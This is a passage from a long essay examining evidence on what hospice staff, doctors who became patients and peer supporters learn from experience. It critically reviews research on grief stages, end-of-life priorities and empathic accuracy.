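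Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist, began interviewing dying patients at a University of Chicago hospital in 1965, after theology students asked her to help them study death. She talked with each patient while students watched through one-way glass, then discussed the interview with the students. By the time she published *On Death and Dying* in 1969, she had interviewed about 200 people. The book includes long extracts from the conversations and describes five reactions: denial, anger, bargaining (such as promising God to behave better in return for more time), depression and acceptance.

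Although her interviews were a good way to discover these reactions, they couldn't reliably show what order the reactions come in. For that, she would have had to see the same patients at regular intervals and note which reactions each one showed, preferably with help from someone who didn't know what she expected. She didn't report how many patients went through the five in order. She also allowed that stages could overlap, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against her theory. If a patient was calm in March and angry in May, a believer in the stages could say that he had never really accepted his death.

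People soon applied the stages to the bereaved as well as the dying. Avis, Stroebe and Schut point out in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (2021) that the 1969 book already applied them to patients' families. Kübler-Ross turned fully to bereavement only in *On Grief and Grieving* (2005), written with David Kessler, who later added meaning as a sixth stage. By then she was warning that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief".

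Many people still treat the stages of grief as a timeline. Avis and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of the public thought it definitely true that grief moves through predictable stages from denial to acceptance, and another 38% thought it probably true. Among mental health professionals, 8% said definitely and 38% probably. *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People’s Needs* reports that 94.8% agreed with the idea in an Italian survey of teachers, the public, and health and social care staff outside mental health. Some family doctors in *General Practitioners’ experiences of bereavement care and their educational support needs* described explaining the stages to bereaved patients.

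### Tests of the stages

Paul Maciejewski, Holly Prigerson and colleagues published the first major test, *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (2007). They followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut and measured disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. They replaced bargaining with yearning, which comes from an older theory of grief. Disbelief was highest at the start, yearning peaked four months after the death, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept growing for two years. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where Prigerson worked, presented this as confirmation of the stages in its announcement, *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*.

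The same data seriously conflict with the theory. LAist reported that acceptance was the most common feeling and often came early, although under the theory it should come last. Yearning was also more prominent than sadness.

Even the order of the peaks doesn't show that anyone went through stages, because the peaks come from averages over many people. Suppose three widows each have one strong reaction: the first feels disbelief in month one, the second anger in month five, and the third depression in month six. The group's averages will peak in the predicted order, although none of the women went through more than one stage.

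Holland and Neimeyer ran a similar study with young adults, some of them bereaved by violence, in *An examination of stage theory of grief* (2010). An entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, reports that they found limited support for the stages. They also found that distress tended to rise again as the second anniversary of the death approached, which doesn't fit a steady progression towards acceptance.

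Stroebe, Schut and Boerner concluded in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals* (2017) that everyone, including bereaved people, should discard the stage theory of grief. They argued that the theory lacks sound evidence, explains little, and does not help clinicians find the mourners at risk. They worried most about people who expect to go through the stages and don't. A widow who never feels angry may think something is wrong with her grief, and her friends may tell her she is in denial.

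All this research concerns the bereaved, but *On Death and Dying* was mainly about the dying. *Pathways to Acceptance in Participants of Advanced Cancer Online Support Groups* notes that little research has examined whether people with advanced cancer go through the stages. Kübler-Ross may have been right that dying people often feel all five emotions, and she deserves credit for interviewing them at a time when many doctors would not tell patients they were dying. But she was wrong to turn a list of reactions into a sequence, and readers made the mistake worse by treating the sequence as a rule.

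### What staff and doulas say they have learned

Shane Sinclair, who later led the review of compassion fatigue, interviewed 30 palliative and hospice professionals in Canada for a study published in 2011. They said dying patients had taught them to live in the present, to look after their spiritual lives and to think about their own deaths. Most thought being around death so often had been good for them.

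The people Sinclair interviewed may well have learned these lessons about how to live. But they had stayed in the job, and colleagues who found the work exhausting or learned nothing from it were more likely to have left. Many interviewees also said an early experience of death had drawn them to the work, so they may have been unusually ready to find meaning in it.

Death doulas are paid or volunteer companions to the dying, named after the birth doulas who support women through labour. They may help a dying person plan a funeral, record stories for the grandchildren, sit with the person overnight or explain the person's wishes to relatives, but they do not usually give medical care. Doulas say they fill gaps that health services leave, and one who stays with a family for months may well hear things that nurses on changing shifts do not.

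There is little research to check this against. When Rawlings and colleagues searched for studies of death doulas in 2018, they found 162 records and could use only five. Some of these compared the doula to an eldest daughter, others to a specialist palliative nurse. The review described what doulas did but couldn't show that dying people were better off with one. Nobody regulates the role, so people can't tell much from the title alone about how many deaths a doula has attended or what training she has had.

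The best-known lessons from the dying come from Bronnie Ware, an Australian who cared for people at home in their last weeks of life. She listed their five most common regrets in a 2009 blog post and later in a bestselling book. They wished they had lived as they wanted rather than as others expected, worked less, expressed their feelings, kept in touch with friends and let themselves be happier. She wrote that every man she nursed regretted working so hard.

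Ware may have remembered her patients well, but nobody can check because she published no recordings or counts. A carer is likely to remember a man who wept about missing his children's youth better than one who had enjoyed his job and talked about football. Ware also came to the work after years in jobs she found unfulfilling, which could have influenced what she asked and what she remembered. Laub misremembered a Holocaust survivor's testimony in a similar way, and Trezise could show this only because the tapes existed. A carer could test Ware's list by asking every patient the same open question, writing down the answer that day and counting how often each answer came up.

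### What patients say matters

*Factors Considered Important at the End of Life* (Steinhauser, Christakis and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1999 survey of four groups of Americans about what matters when someone is dying. The respondents were 340 seriously ill patients, 332 recently bereaved relatives, 361 doctors and 429 other care providers (nurses, social workers, chaplains and hospice volunteers). Each person said whether they agreed that each of 44 items was important. The items came from earlier focus groups and interviews with patients, relatives and staff.

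More than 70% of every group thought 26 of the items were important, including freedom from pain, being kept clean and saying goodbye. The groups disagreed most about how much to talk and how long to fight the illness.

| Percentage who thought it important | Patients | Bereaved relatives | Doctors | Other care providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having someone who will listen | 95 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
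| Being free of pain | 93 | 95 | 99 | 97 |
| Discussing personal fears | 61 | 80 | 88 | 94 |
| Talking about the meaning of death | 58 | 72 | 66 | 86 |
| Using all treatments, whatever the chance of recovery | 48 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Dying at home | 35 | 30 | 44 | 46 |

Almost every nurse, chaplain, social worker and volunteer thought it important for dying people to discuss their fears, but only 61% of patients agreed. About 28% were neutral and few disagreed, yet 90% wanted a doctor they could discuss their fears with. Many patients apparently want someone to be available even if they feel no great need to talk. Meyerend's habit of waiting for patients to raise the serious question suits them better than asking everyone about fear.

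Experienced listeners could get this wrong. A chaplain talks longest with the patients who like to talk about dying, so most of what she hears about it comes from them.

Doctors were also less likely than patients to think it important to be able to help others (44% compared with 88%) and to be mentally aware (65% compared with 92%). When the four groups ranked nine items by importance, all of them put freedom from pain first. Patients ranked mental awareness an average of only 1.5 places lower, while doctors ranked it 3.8 places lower and other care providers 3.1. Doctors and other care providers may therefore be too willing to trade alertness for pain relief, even though the other care providers spend more time at the bedside.

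The gap over treatment is harder to judge. Nearly half the patients wanted every available treatment tried, and almost no professionals agreed. Steinhauser and colleagues suggest that staff know more about what these treatments involve, and they cite a study in which patients were less likely to want resuscitation after learning about it. But most of the patients did not want to be connected to machines, so "all available treatments" may have meant something different to them than to the professionals. American hospice staff also see a skewed sample of patients, since most have agreed to forgo attempts at a cure and few want to keep fighting the disease.

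The survey is an imperfect test of hospice workers. Only the 105 volunteers certainly worked in hospice, and Steinhauser and colleagues combined their answers with everyone else's. The patients came from the health system for military veterans, and 78% of them were men, while 73% of the other care providers were women. Adjusting for sex, religion and other differences did not remove the gap over talking about the meaning of death. Timing might explain part of the gap. The patients were seriously ill, but many were not yet close to death, and some may have wanted to talk later, as a hospice volunteer might know from experience.

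### Imagined and actual last writings

Goranson and Gray (2017), in *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*, compared blog posts by dying people with posts by healthy people who imagined they were dying. Their team collected the 597 posts that 25 bloggers who died of cancer or ALS wrote in their last three months. They then asked 45 healthy people to imagine having terminal cancer and a few months to live, and to write a post.

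A word-counting program classed 1.70% of the patients' words as negative, compared with 2.25% of the words in the imagined posts. The difference is real but small, amounting to one fewer negative word in a post of about 166 words, the typical length of the imagined posts. Positive words made up about the same share of both, 3.43% and 3.61%. Online volunteers judged the patients' posts more positive and less negative than the imagined ones, but trained research assistants judged them only less negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotions Expressed by the Dying Are Unexpectedly Positive* states that the patients used "considerably more positive emotion words", but the word counts do not support this.

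The patients used more positive words as death approached, and no more negative ones. Gray attributes this to daily life going on. A woman with a month to live still writes about her sister's visit and the cat, while a healthy person imagining that month thinks only about dying.

The second study used the last statements of prisoners executed in Texas and found a larger difference. Negative words made up 2.61% of the real statements and 7.00% of those that 117 other people imagined, and the real ones also contained more positive words. Here too the result depended on the method, since the trained assistants judged the two sets equally negative. In another test, 151 people read a mixture of real and imagined statements and could not tell which were which, even though the two sets differed on average.

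People may also write more cheerfully than they feel. Bloggers know their families are reading, and a condemned man may want to comfort his mother. The bloggers also chose to write in public, which most dying people don't do. There were only 25 of them, and the main comparison counted their 597 posts as if each came from a different person, so a few prolific writers could have strongly affected the result.

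Quartz's *The things dying people care about reveal a lot* presented the findings as support for what hospice workers have long known, that dying has moments of light as well as fear. Hospice workers may have known this, but the researchers did not ask any. A repeat of the first study could have experienced nurses write the imagined posts. If the nurses' posts were closer to the real ones than other people's were, that would be good evidence that the nurses had learned something about how dying people feel.

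### The patients who cannot speak

Dying people say less as they get sicker, so listeners hear more about the earlier part of dying than about the end. Steinhauser and colleagues sent their survey to 500 patients, but 56 had moved or died before it could reach them, and those who answered were well enough to fill it in. Bloggers presumably post on their better days and stop when they become too weak to type, which could make the final weeks look happier than they were. Of the 500 prisoners in the Texas records, 104 made no last statement.

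Hospice workers are often with a patient at the end, when he may be asleep or too confused to talk. They have to judge his state from his face, breathing and movements, and observers who judge pain from faces tend to underestimate it. If he is restless and grows calm after a dose of morphine, the nurse has some reason to think he was in pain, but he can't tell her afterwards whether she was right. People revived after their hearts stop sometimes describe what they remember, but what they went through may differ from dying of cancer over several days. When a nurse decides whether a patient who can't speak needs more morphine, she relies on what she can see and on what other patients told her while they could still talk.

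## What doctors discover when they become patients

A doctor who survives a serious illness can compare the experience with what her patients had told her. Anything that surprised her is something their accounts had not taught her. A hospice nurse can't do the same with dying, because she can't go through it and then return to work.

A doctor who falls ill may be surprised by what it is like, but her surprise doesn't prove that words cannot convey the experience. Her patients may never have mentioned what surprised her, or they may have mentioned it often while she paid no attention. If they had complained about it for years, she probably hadn't listened. Only surprises that neither explanation accounts for support the philosophers who hold that a person has to have an experience to know what it is like.

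### Klitzman's interviews

Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, lost his sister in the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. He became depressed and did not recognise it for a while, according to CBS News' *When Doctors Become Patients*. The Association of American Medical Colleges quotes him as saying that he "had not appreciated" what his grieving and depressed patients went through. He decided to find out how other doctors react when they fall ill.

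Klitzman's book *When Doctors Become Patients* (2007) covers 70 doctors, according to Wilson's (2008) review of the same title. Two of his journal articles cover 50 people: 48 doctors, a dentist and a medical student. In *Views and approaches toward risks and benefits among doctors who become patients*, Klitzman (2006) says he interviewed each of them twice, for two hours each time, about their lives before and after diagnosis. Twenty-seven had HIV, and the others had illnesses such as cancer, heart disease and hepatitis. Forty were men, and all but one were white. They volunteered after seeing emails, websites or newsletter advertisements, or hearing about the study from someone else.

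Interviews like these can show what kinds of surprise ill doctors report, but not how common each kind is. Klitzman met the doctors only after they had fallen ill, so he had to rely on their memories of what they used to think.

### Side effects

Many of the doctors said they had not grasped how distressing side effects could be. A psychiatrist who took lithium for bipolar disorder found the weight gain the hardest part of her treatment. She was 50 pounds overweight, and thought her male colleagues didn't appreciate what that meant for someone hoping to find a boyfriend.

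She learned this by taking lithium, but any patient could have told her that the weight bothered them more than anything else. Klitzman thinks doctors learn in training to treat such effects as unimportant because they don't count as diagnoses. That would also help explain why doctors in cancer trials failed to record side effects that patients said troubled them "very much".

The physical feeling of a side effect is harder to convey, since a healthy doctor who imagines a patient's nausea by recalling his own may picture something milder. After their own illnesses, some of Klitzman's doctors became less likely to "blow off mild symptoms" such as nausea and fatigue. They may have learned how bad these symptoms feel, or only that they should take them seriously, and we can't tell which from the interviews.

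### Waiting and uncertainty

*"Patient-time", "doctor-time", and "institution-time"* (Klitzman, 2007) reports that several doctors were astonished at how angry they became in waiting rooms. One had an appointment at 11:30, did not see his doctor until after noon and "was driven up the wall". Waiting for test results was worse, and as doctors they had not realised how much longer a week seems to someone who may have cancer.

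Patients had been saying for decades that waiting for test results worried them. *Teaching Physicians To Be Patient* (Brunton and Radecki, 1992) cites a 1978 study of hospital patients who were worrying about their chest X-rays because nobody had told them the X-rays were normal. After falling ill, one of Klitzman's doctors, a radiologist, began interrupting whatever he was doing to give patients their results, but he could have learned to do this from the study.

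Fitzhugh Mullan's discovery is harder to attribute to inattention. He was an American doctor who developed a cancer in his chest at 32. In *Seasons of Survival*, an essay published in 1985, he argued that medicine sorted cancer patients into the cured and the not cured, and so overlooked much of what follows treatment, such as the fear that the cancer will return. He proposed three stages of survival and compared former patients to people rescued from drowning and then left coughing on the dock. Other survivors must have mentioned their fears to doctors. But a doctor who thought his job ended with the cure had no obvious category for such remarks, much as the woman in Fricker's example had no term for sexual harassment. Mullan supplied some of the missing terms, which healthy doctors could then learn.

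### Loss of standing

In 2008 Rana Awdish was finishing her training in critical care at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit when a benign tumour burst in her liver. She nearly bled to death, had a stroke and lost her baby seven months into the pregnancy. She described what followed in *A View from the Edge* (Awdish, 2017) and in a later book, *In Shock*. In an IHI interview, *What Happens When Health Care Providers Fail One of Their Own?*, she said that she had authority in the hospital as a physician but did not feel able to voice her needs or fears as a patient. She concluded that patients who lacked her vocabulary and didn't know the people in the room must often feel the same.

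Doctors may have heard less about this from patients than about waiting, because people who feel powerless tend not to complain. Even Klitzman's doctors found it hard to ask their own physicians to present information less coldly. But silence can't be the whole explanation, because Wilson, a practising physician, recognised the problems from reading the book, without being ill himself. He wrote that he cringed at its stories of ignored symptoms and lost dignity, and remembered being guilty of the same things. He may have found the stories easier to believe because other doctors told them.

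Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that he had too much authority as a patient. He was an expert on the oesophagus and developed cancer there. Specialists gave him conflicting advice about further treatment after surgery, and he and his family became more and more distressed, until a friend told him that what he needed was a doctor. He let one decide for him and felt immense relief. In *Arrogance*, published in 1980 after his death, he argued that patients often need their doctor to take charge. A letter to the journal, also titled *Arrogance* (1981), objected that his "highly atypical predicament" may have influenced his view. This seems right. Few patients have a dozen experts to consult, and someone who has never had much say in her treatment may not want to give up what she has.

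### A statistic about oneself

The night before an operation, one of the surgeons in Klitzman's study heard from his own doctor that he had a 5% chance of dying. He couldn't sleep, and thought he would have slept better if the doctor had said he had a 95% chance of surviving. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described such framing effects long before, in 1981. A year after that, Barbara McNeil and colleagues reported that doctors, like patients, found lung cancer surgery less attractive when they read about the chances of dying rather than the chances of living.

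Doctors who knew how to read statistics still could not tell from a survival rate what would happen to them, because it describes a group. Klitzman's doctors expressed this as "N = 1", meaning that only their own case mattered. Many wanted someone to tell them whether their odds were "good" or "bad", though researchers advise doctors to avoid such vague verdicts. An internist had routinely told people with HIV that good treatments existed and many patients did well for years. When he tested positive himself, he was shocked and numb, and what he had told his patients did not help him.

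Paul Kalanithi was training as a neurosurgeon at Stanford when he learned at 36 that he had advanced lung cancer. In *How Long Have I Got Left?*, a 2014 essay in *The New York Times*, he wrote that as a doctor he had avoided giving patients exact survival figures. As a patient he wanted them, but his oncologist would not discuss them. He would have spent the time with his family if he had three months left, written a book if he had a year, and gone back to surgery if he had ten years, but he could not tell from a survival curve which to do.

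When patients asked how long they had left, doctors heard a request for a number, but many patients were asking what to do with the rest of their lives. The question's meaning is the best candidate for something doctors learn from being ill rather than from accounts of illness, because they already had the facts and had heard the question many times. Even so, Kalanithi explained in a few sentences why a number wasn't enough, and healthy readers can understand his reasons without feeling the dread that made the question urgent.

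### Small remarks

In intensive care, Awdish overheard a surgical resident say that she had "been trying to die on us". She was trying desperately not to die, and the remark seemed to make her an adversary, she told KFF Health News in *Terrifying Brush With Death Drives Doctor To Fight For Patients*. *This physician almost died in her own hospital*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she then remembered using the phrase herself during her training. Her colleagues also asked questions such as "Are you sure your pain is an eight?" On the night of her collapse, she saw on the ultrasound screen that her baby's heart had stopped, and the resident holding the scanner asked her to show him, according to DocCheck.

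Other hospital workers treated Awdish with great tact. The X-ray technicians who came each morning covered her sleeping husband with a lead apron so they wouldn't have to wake him. Her chart still contained an infant's wristband, so the porters told the technicians that the baby had died and warned them not to ask about it. Later, when her premature son was in intensive care, a car park attendant noticed how long she stayed every day and said he hoped whoever she was visiting would be all right. Awdish learned only through a catastrophe what these workers apparently knew from looking. Some of them may have had losses of their own, but people don't need such losses to notice a sleeping man or a wristband.

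### Whether illness changes later practice

Several of the doctors Klitzman interviewed said they tried to give test results sooner, and some said they showed patients their scans more often because pictures had helped them understand their own condition. But most found it hard to acknowledge that they had kept their own patients waiting. An internist with HIV said he now understood how long everything took, but that there was "only so much I can change what I do". Many also still gave patients figures when they thought reassurance would help more, because appointments were short and insurers paid better for procedures than for examinations. Klitzman did not interview the doctors' patients, who might have noticed more or less change than the doctors reported.

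Awdish tried to change the hospital. Henry Ford Health System's *Physician’s Near-Death Experience Inspires Campaign to Boost More Effective Patient Communication* (2017) describes courses in which staff practise difficult conversations with actors, and an orientation that teaches new employees to recognise avoidable suffering. The announcement doesn't report any results from patients. The courses are based on the assumption that people who have never been critically ill can learn much of what Awdish found out.

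### Healthy doctors who pretend to be patients

Stephen Brunton was hospitalized with an eye condition during his training, and he told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was probably the most important learning experience of his career. From 1987, he arranged for new family doctors at a hospital in Long Beach, California, to spend about 18 hours of their first day there as patients under false names. Most of the staff did not know who they were. Some of the doctors wore casts or had intravenous lines, and one was supposed to be mute.

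Brunton and Radecki questioned 30 of these residents before and after the stay. Beforehand, 37% said they understood what patients go through when they enter hospital, and afterwards 77% said so. The other 23% pointed out that they had felt no serious pain or fear and had known they would go home the next day.

They had a point, and the stay may even have misled some of their colleagues. Before it, the residents thought patients worried most about their prognosis, pain and death. Afterwards they put more weight on comfort, control and privacy. Those matter to patients too, but they are naturally the main concerns of someone who isn't ill.

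Between six months and four and a half years later, 87% said the stay had affected their work as residents, and 73% said it still made them rethink how they practised. They said they ordered fewer unnecessary tests, explained the rest more fully and told patients when to expect a visit. Brunton and Radecki relied on these accounts rather than the hospital's records, which could have shown whether the doctors ordered fewer tests than earlier residents had.

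More recent simulations are shorter and no better tested. In *Intern as Patient*, Nelson, Germann and colleagues (2017) had ten new emergency doctors spend three hours as crash victims or their relatives. Those playing victims found that neck collars hurt and that they could see only the ceiling when strapped to a board. Eight of the ten discussed the exercise four months later, and one said that after working twelve days in a row "you kind of forget". They were speaking to the teachers who had organised the exercise, which gave them a reason not to criticise it.

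In *A Taste of Our Own Medicine* (Portieles Peña and Weber, 2025), 58 students and residents spent 50 minutes trying collars, crutches and thickened water, which hospitals give to people who have trouble swallowing. All but one said the exercise helped them empathise with patients. But Portieles Peña and Weber mention another simulation that residents rated favourably but that produced no measurable gain in empathy, so favourable ratings are weak evidence that these exercises work.

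Listening or watching may have some of the same effect. In *Teaching empathy to medical students*, McNally, Haque and colleagues (2022) report that eight students felt empathy both when they tried a simulation and when they heard a patient's story, though the simulation stirred more feeling. *Medical Students' Attitudes Toward Non-Adherent Patients* describes an older experiment in which some people played a wheelchair user and others only watched. Both groups reported more positive views afterwards.

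### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

Doctors who write about their illnesses are probably not typical. A doctor who received excellent care and learned nothing new has little reason to write a memoir or answer Klitzman's advertisement. At Long Beach, where every new resident had to take part, 73% felt positive about their care and 7% felt negative. The residents weren't really ill, but the contrast with the memoirs suggests that published accounts overrepresent bad experiences.

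Memoirs may also leave things out. *Unsung Heroes* compares physicians' autobiographies with interviews of gay Canadian doctors who treated people with HIV and AIDS. The themes were very similar, but some that came up in the interviews were missing from the autobiographies.

In hindsight, doctors can underestimate how much they knew before they became ill. The Long Beach residents answered the same questions before and after their hospital stay. Nearly all of them already knew that a hospital stay is not restful and that patients lose control over their lives. Afterwards they said the same things more emphatically and with examples. If they had answered only after the stay, they might have described these as discoveries. Some of what ill doctors call new knowledge may likewise be things they already knew that now matter more to them.

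Doctors are also unusual patients, because they may get better care than most. Arnold Relman, another former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, broke his neck at 90 and wrote that he had never before understood how much good nursing contributes to a patient's safety and comfort. *New Politics* (2014) quotes someone who replied to his article that his fame had surely helped his care, and asked how "John Doe" would have fared. The doctors Klitzman interviewed thought other physicians returned their calls sooner than a lay patient's.

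Medical knowledge can make being ill worse, though. Awdish, unable to speak because of a breathing tube, looked at the angle of her bed and the drugs on her drip to work out whether she was dying. Being ignored may also hurt doctors more than other patients because they are used to being important. Klitzman thought some of their anger in waiting rooms came from this loss of status. A doctor who assumes all patients mind being ignored as much could be wrong about people who have always had to wait in offices.

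Klitzman found similar themes whatever illness the doctors had, which suggests that what they learned about waiting, cold explanations and careless remarks applies fairly widely. Their knowledge of symptoms is much narrower. An internist who has waited for his own HIV result knows something about waiting for a biopsy result, but he has not learned how it feels to take lithium or to wake at night unable to get enough air.

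## Whether having been through it makes a better helper

Klitzman's doctors became patients by accident, but peer support workers are hired to help others through a hardship because they have lived through it themselves. A peer support worker might have spent months on psychiatric wards and now visit people who have just left one. Alcoholics Anonymous has relied on the same idea since the 1930s, with unpaid helpers.

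### Experiential and professional knowledge

In a 1976 article on self-help groups, the sociologist Thomasina Borkman named this kind of knowledge "experiential knowledge" and defined it as truth that people learn from living through something, rather than by reasoning about it, observing it or thinking over what others tell them. Professional knowledge is what a specialised occupation develops, applies and passes on to its members. For example, a speech therapist knows which techniques have helped people who stammer, while a man who stammers knows which of them he can still manage when a receptionist is waiting for his name.

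Borkman used "experiential expertise" to mean skill at handling a problem by drawing on one's experience of it. She did not think that having the problem was enough to make someone an expert, and members of the same group could have more or less of this skill. One person's experience may also be peculiar to him. A member who has listened to twenty others can tell which parts are common, so a veteran of a self-help group has learned much of what he knows secondhand.

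Some services also consult "experts by experience", people who advise, teach or inspect because they have used a service themselves. England's care regulator, for example, takes them on inspections to talk with patients and families.

People who favour hiring peers argue that a peer may understand clients better, that clients may tell her more, and that her recovery shows them recovery is possible. They add that she may know things clinicians don't think to mention, such as how to get through a job interview on a drug that dries the mouth. These claims are independent, so a peer could be useful even if she understood her clients' feelings no better than anyone else.

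In two studies reported in *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020), about 77% and 81% of participants said that people who have had a similar experience understand someone's emotions more accurately.

### Tests of accuracy

In 2010 Sara Hodges and colleagues tested whether having been through an experience helps people understand others who have. They filmed 20 women talking about having recently had their first baby, then showed the videos to three groups of 20 women: new mothers, women pregnant with their first child and women who had never been pregnant. The viewers tried to work out what the speakers had been thinking. The new mothers expressed more concern for the speakers and said they understood them better, but they were no better at guessing individual thoughts. They were more accurate only in guessing attitudes stereotypical of new mothers, and only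 compared with the women who had never been pregnant. They also tended to project their own experiences onto the speakers.

The speakers seemed to feel more understood when they knew that a viewer had been through the same thing. So a peer may comfort a client by mentioning her own history, even if that history hasn't helped her to read the client. With only 20 viewers in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

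Israelashvili and colleagues ran four larger studies, with 803 people in total, and expected experience to help. Participants watched young women describe troubles such as a cheating partner, a fight with a parent or a parent's illness. They rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with her own. This score penalises an observer who gets the pattern of emotions right but their strength wrong, unlike the correlation used in many tests of empathic accuracy.

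People who reported more similar experience were less accurate in all four studies. In the pooled results, someone one standard deviation higher in similarity was about 0.37 standard deviations lower in accuracy. In the first two studies, participants could count things that had happened to people they knew, so those results did not separate firsthand from secondhand familiarity. The last two studies asked only about participants' own lives and found the same pattern.

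The fourth study looked for a reason. After each video, participants rated their own distress and their concern for the speaker. The overall association between experience and accuracy was −0.32, which the researchers divided into three parts:

−0.32 = −0.19 (through distress) + 0.06 (through concern) − 0.19 (unexplained)

People with a similar experience felt more upset, which went with lower accuracy, and more concern, which went with slightly higher accuracy. Someone listening to a friend describe her divorce may start thinking about her own. But distress explains only part of the lower accuracy, and an equally large part was unrelated to distress or concern as the study measured them.

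Careless answers could also produce some of this result. In the first study, ratings of similar experience and of the speakers' emotions both averaged 1.9 out of 6. A participant who clicked at random would average about 3 on both scales, and so seem to have more experience and be less accurate than most. The researchers excluded nobody from the first two studies. In the last two, they excluded people who rushed or failed both attention questions, which would still let some careless participants through.

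A laboratory study, *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding*, is harder to explain that way. Young women watched one woman tell an emotional story from her life, then watched it again while continuously rating how the speaker felt. They also retold the story in the first person, and two coders checked the retelling against a list of 66 facts. The 31 listeners who had been through something similar tracked the speaker's feelings less accurately than the 41 who had not, and recalled about three fewer facts. Those with a similar experience may have filled in parts of her story from their own.

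But this study used only one speaker, and listeners reported whether they had a similar experience at the end, as they did after each video in the study by Israelashvili's team. A listener who misremembered the story as closer to her own life might have reported a similar experience because of that mistake. Together, the experiments give little support to the belief that shared experience makes people more accurate. The evidence that it makes them less accurate is fairly consistent, but no researcher assigned anyone to have the experience.

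Familiarity may also be a drawback for fathers. Veistola, Bos and colleagues (2024) tested 1,046 men in two online studies for *Men's Empathy Toward Children's Emotions Across the Transition to Fatherhood*. Fathers of infants responded more strongly to pictures of children than childless men did, but fathers of older children were worse than childless men at naming children's emotions from photographs of their eyes. The researchers suggest that experienced fathers may have grown used to childcare and pay less close attention. However, looking after a child is more like a nurse's experience than a patient's, and the studies compared different men instead of following the same men over time.

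### Why stereotypes can help

The small advantage Hodges found for new mothers concerned typical attitudes. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues at the University of Oregon later examined how much typical beliefs help people who lack the experience. They showed 161 students videos of 14 new mothers, pausing wherever the mother had reported a thought so that the students could write down what they supposed it was. Other people scored the guesses against the thoughts the mothers had reported, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100.

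The students averaged 24. To see how much of that came from general knowledge, the researchers also scored guesses against the wrong thoughts. Guesses averaged 20 when paired with a different thought by the same woman, and 17 when paired with another woman's thought. Most of the students' apparent accuracy therefore came from knowing what new mothers tend to think.

Students did better when they guessed something typical, mainly because many of the thoughts were typical too. One woman had been thinking about how exhausting a newborn is and how hard it was to find time for herself. Another felt sad, as if "the pre-baby me has been lost". The researchers' statistical model gives these predicted scores:

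| | Untypical guess | Typical guess |
|---|---|---|
| Untypical thought | 21 | 25 |
| Typical thought | 18 | 35 |

A typical guess gains about 17 points when the woman is thinking something typical and only 4 when she isn't. A student who assumes that every new mother is tired but happy will often be right, but will miss the woman grieving for her former life, who may need help most. A doctor who predicts that every unconscious patient wants treatment because most do has the same weakness. The stereotype of new mothers is also fairly accurate and mostly kind. Lewis and colleagues expect that relying on an inaccurate one would lower accuracy, though they did not test this.

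Differences between the students accounted for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the thoughts accounted for 19%. If that holds outside a class of undergraduates, no trait of the listener can matter very much on this kind of test, whether kindness, training or having had a baby.

Simple statistics show why a person's own experience can be a worse guide than the typical case. Suppose that people's distress after losing a job varies around an average with variance σ². A helper predicts a new client's distress from the average of n people's experiences. If those people and the client are independent draws from the same population, then

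expected squared error = σ² + σ²/n

The first term comes from how much the client differs from the average, and the second from the error in estimating that average from a small sample. A helper who relies only on her own job loss has n = 1, so her expected squared error is 2σ². With two experiences it falls to 1.5σ², and with twenty to 1.05σ². If σ is two points on a ten-point scale, going from one experience to twenty reduces her typical error from about 2.8 points to just over 2. Hearing more accounts after that barely helps, and only learning something about this particular client can bring the squared error below σ².

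The formula assumes that the helper is no more like this client than she is like anyone else. If helpers and clients are similar enough that their distress has a correlation above 0.5, the helper's own experience predicts the client's distress better than the general average does. A service could try to reach that correlation by matching people on more than a diagnosis. In Borkman's self-help groups, members don't have to rely on their own experience alone, because they hear about many others. The formula also assumes that other people's accounts are accurate, though tellers edit them and listeners mishear them.

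### People who coped and people who didn't

A peer may also be less forgiving than an outsider. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, argue that people who have got through an ordeal forget how bad it felt but remember that they managed it. The forgetting is the hot-cold empathy gap applied to a person's own past. Together, the forgetting and the remembering make the ordeal seem easier than it was, so someone who gives up seems more to blame.

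They first tested this in Chicago at a polar plunge, where people jump into icy water. The 54 participants read about Pat, who waits in his swimming trunks and then goes home without jumping. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion for him averaged 4.6 among people who had not yet jumped and 3.5 among those who answered in the week after jumping. Those who had jumped also felt more contempt for him.

Perhaps they had found out that the water wasn't so bad. To check, the researchers gave some students a tiring test in which they memorised nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. They then told all the students about an employee who had given up on the same test halfway. Students who had taken the test a week earlier rated his competence at 42 out of 100. Those who had never taken it gave him 47, and those still tired from it gave him 54. The tired students knew just as well what the test was like, so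 knowledge of the task can't explain why the students who had taken it a week earlier rated him more harshly.

A survey of 227 Americans found the same order. Respondents read about a man who could not find work and started selling drugs. Compassion for him averaged 4.4 among people who had been unemployed in the past, 4.8 among those who had never been unemployed and 5.2 among those looking for work at the time.

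These differences are modest when the choice is between a recovered helper and an inexperienced one. The main statistical tests compared people who had got through the ordeal with the other two groups combined, and much of the gap came from the sympathy of people who were still going through it. People who had got through it differed from those who had never faced it by about five points out of 100 in the student experiment and less than half a point out of seven in the survey.

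Past experience does not make people harsher towards everyone. In another experiment, people who had endured an ordeal judged someone who was coping with it more favourably than inexperienced people did. Ruttan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adults who had had acne when younger felt more for a teenager with it. The risk of harsher judgement is mainly to clients who relapse, drop out or lose their temper, and peer support workers meet many such clients. But nobody in these experiments was a trained helper. Many peer workers also still live with their illness, which may make them more like the tired students than the recovered ones.

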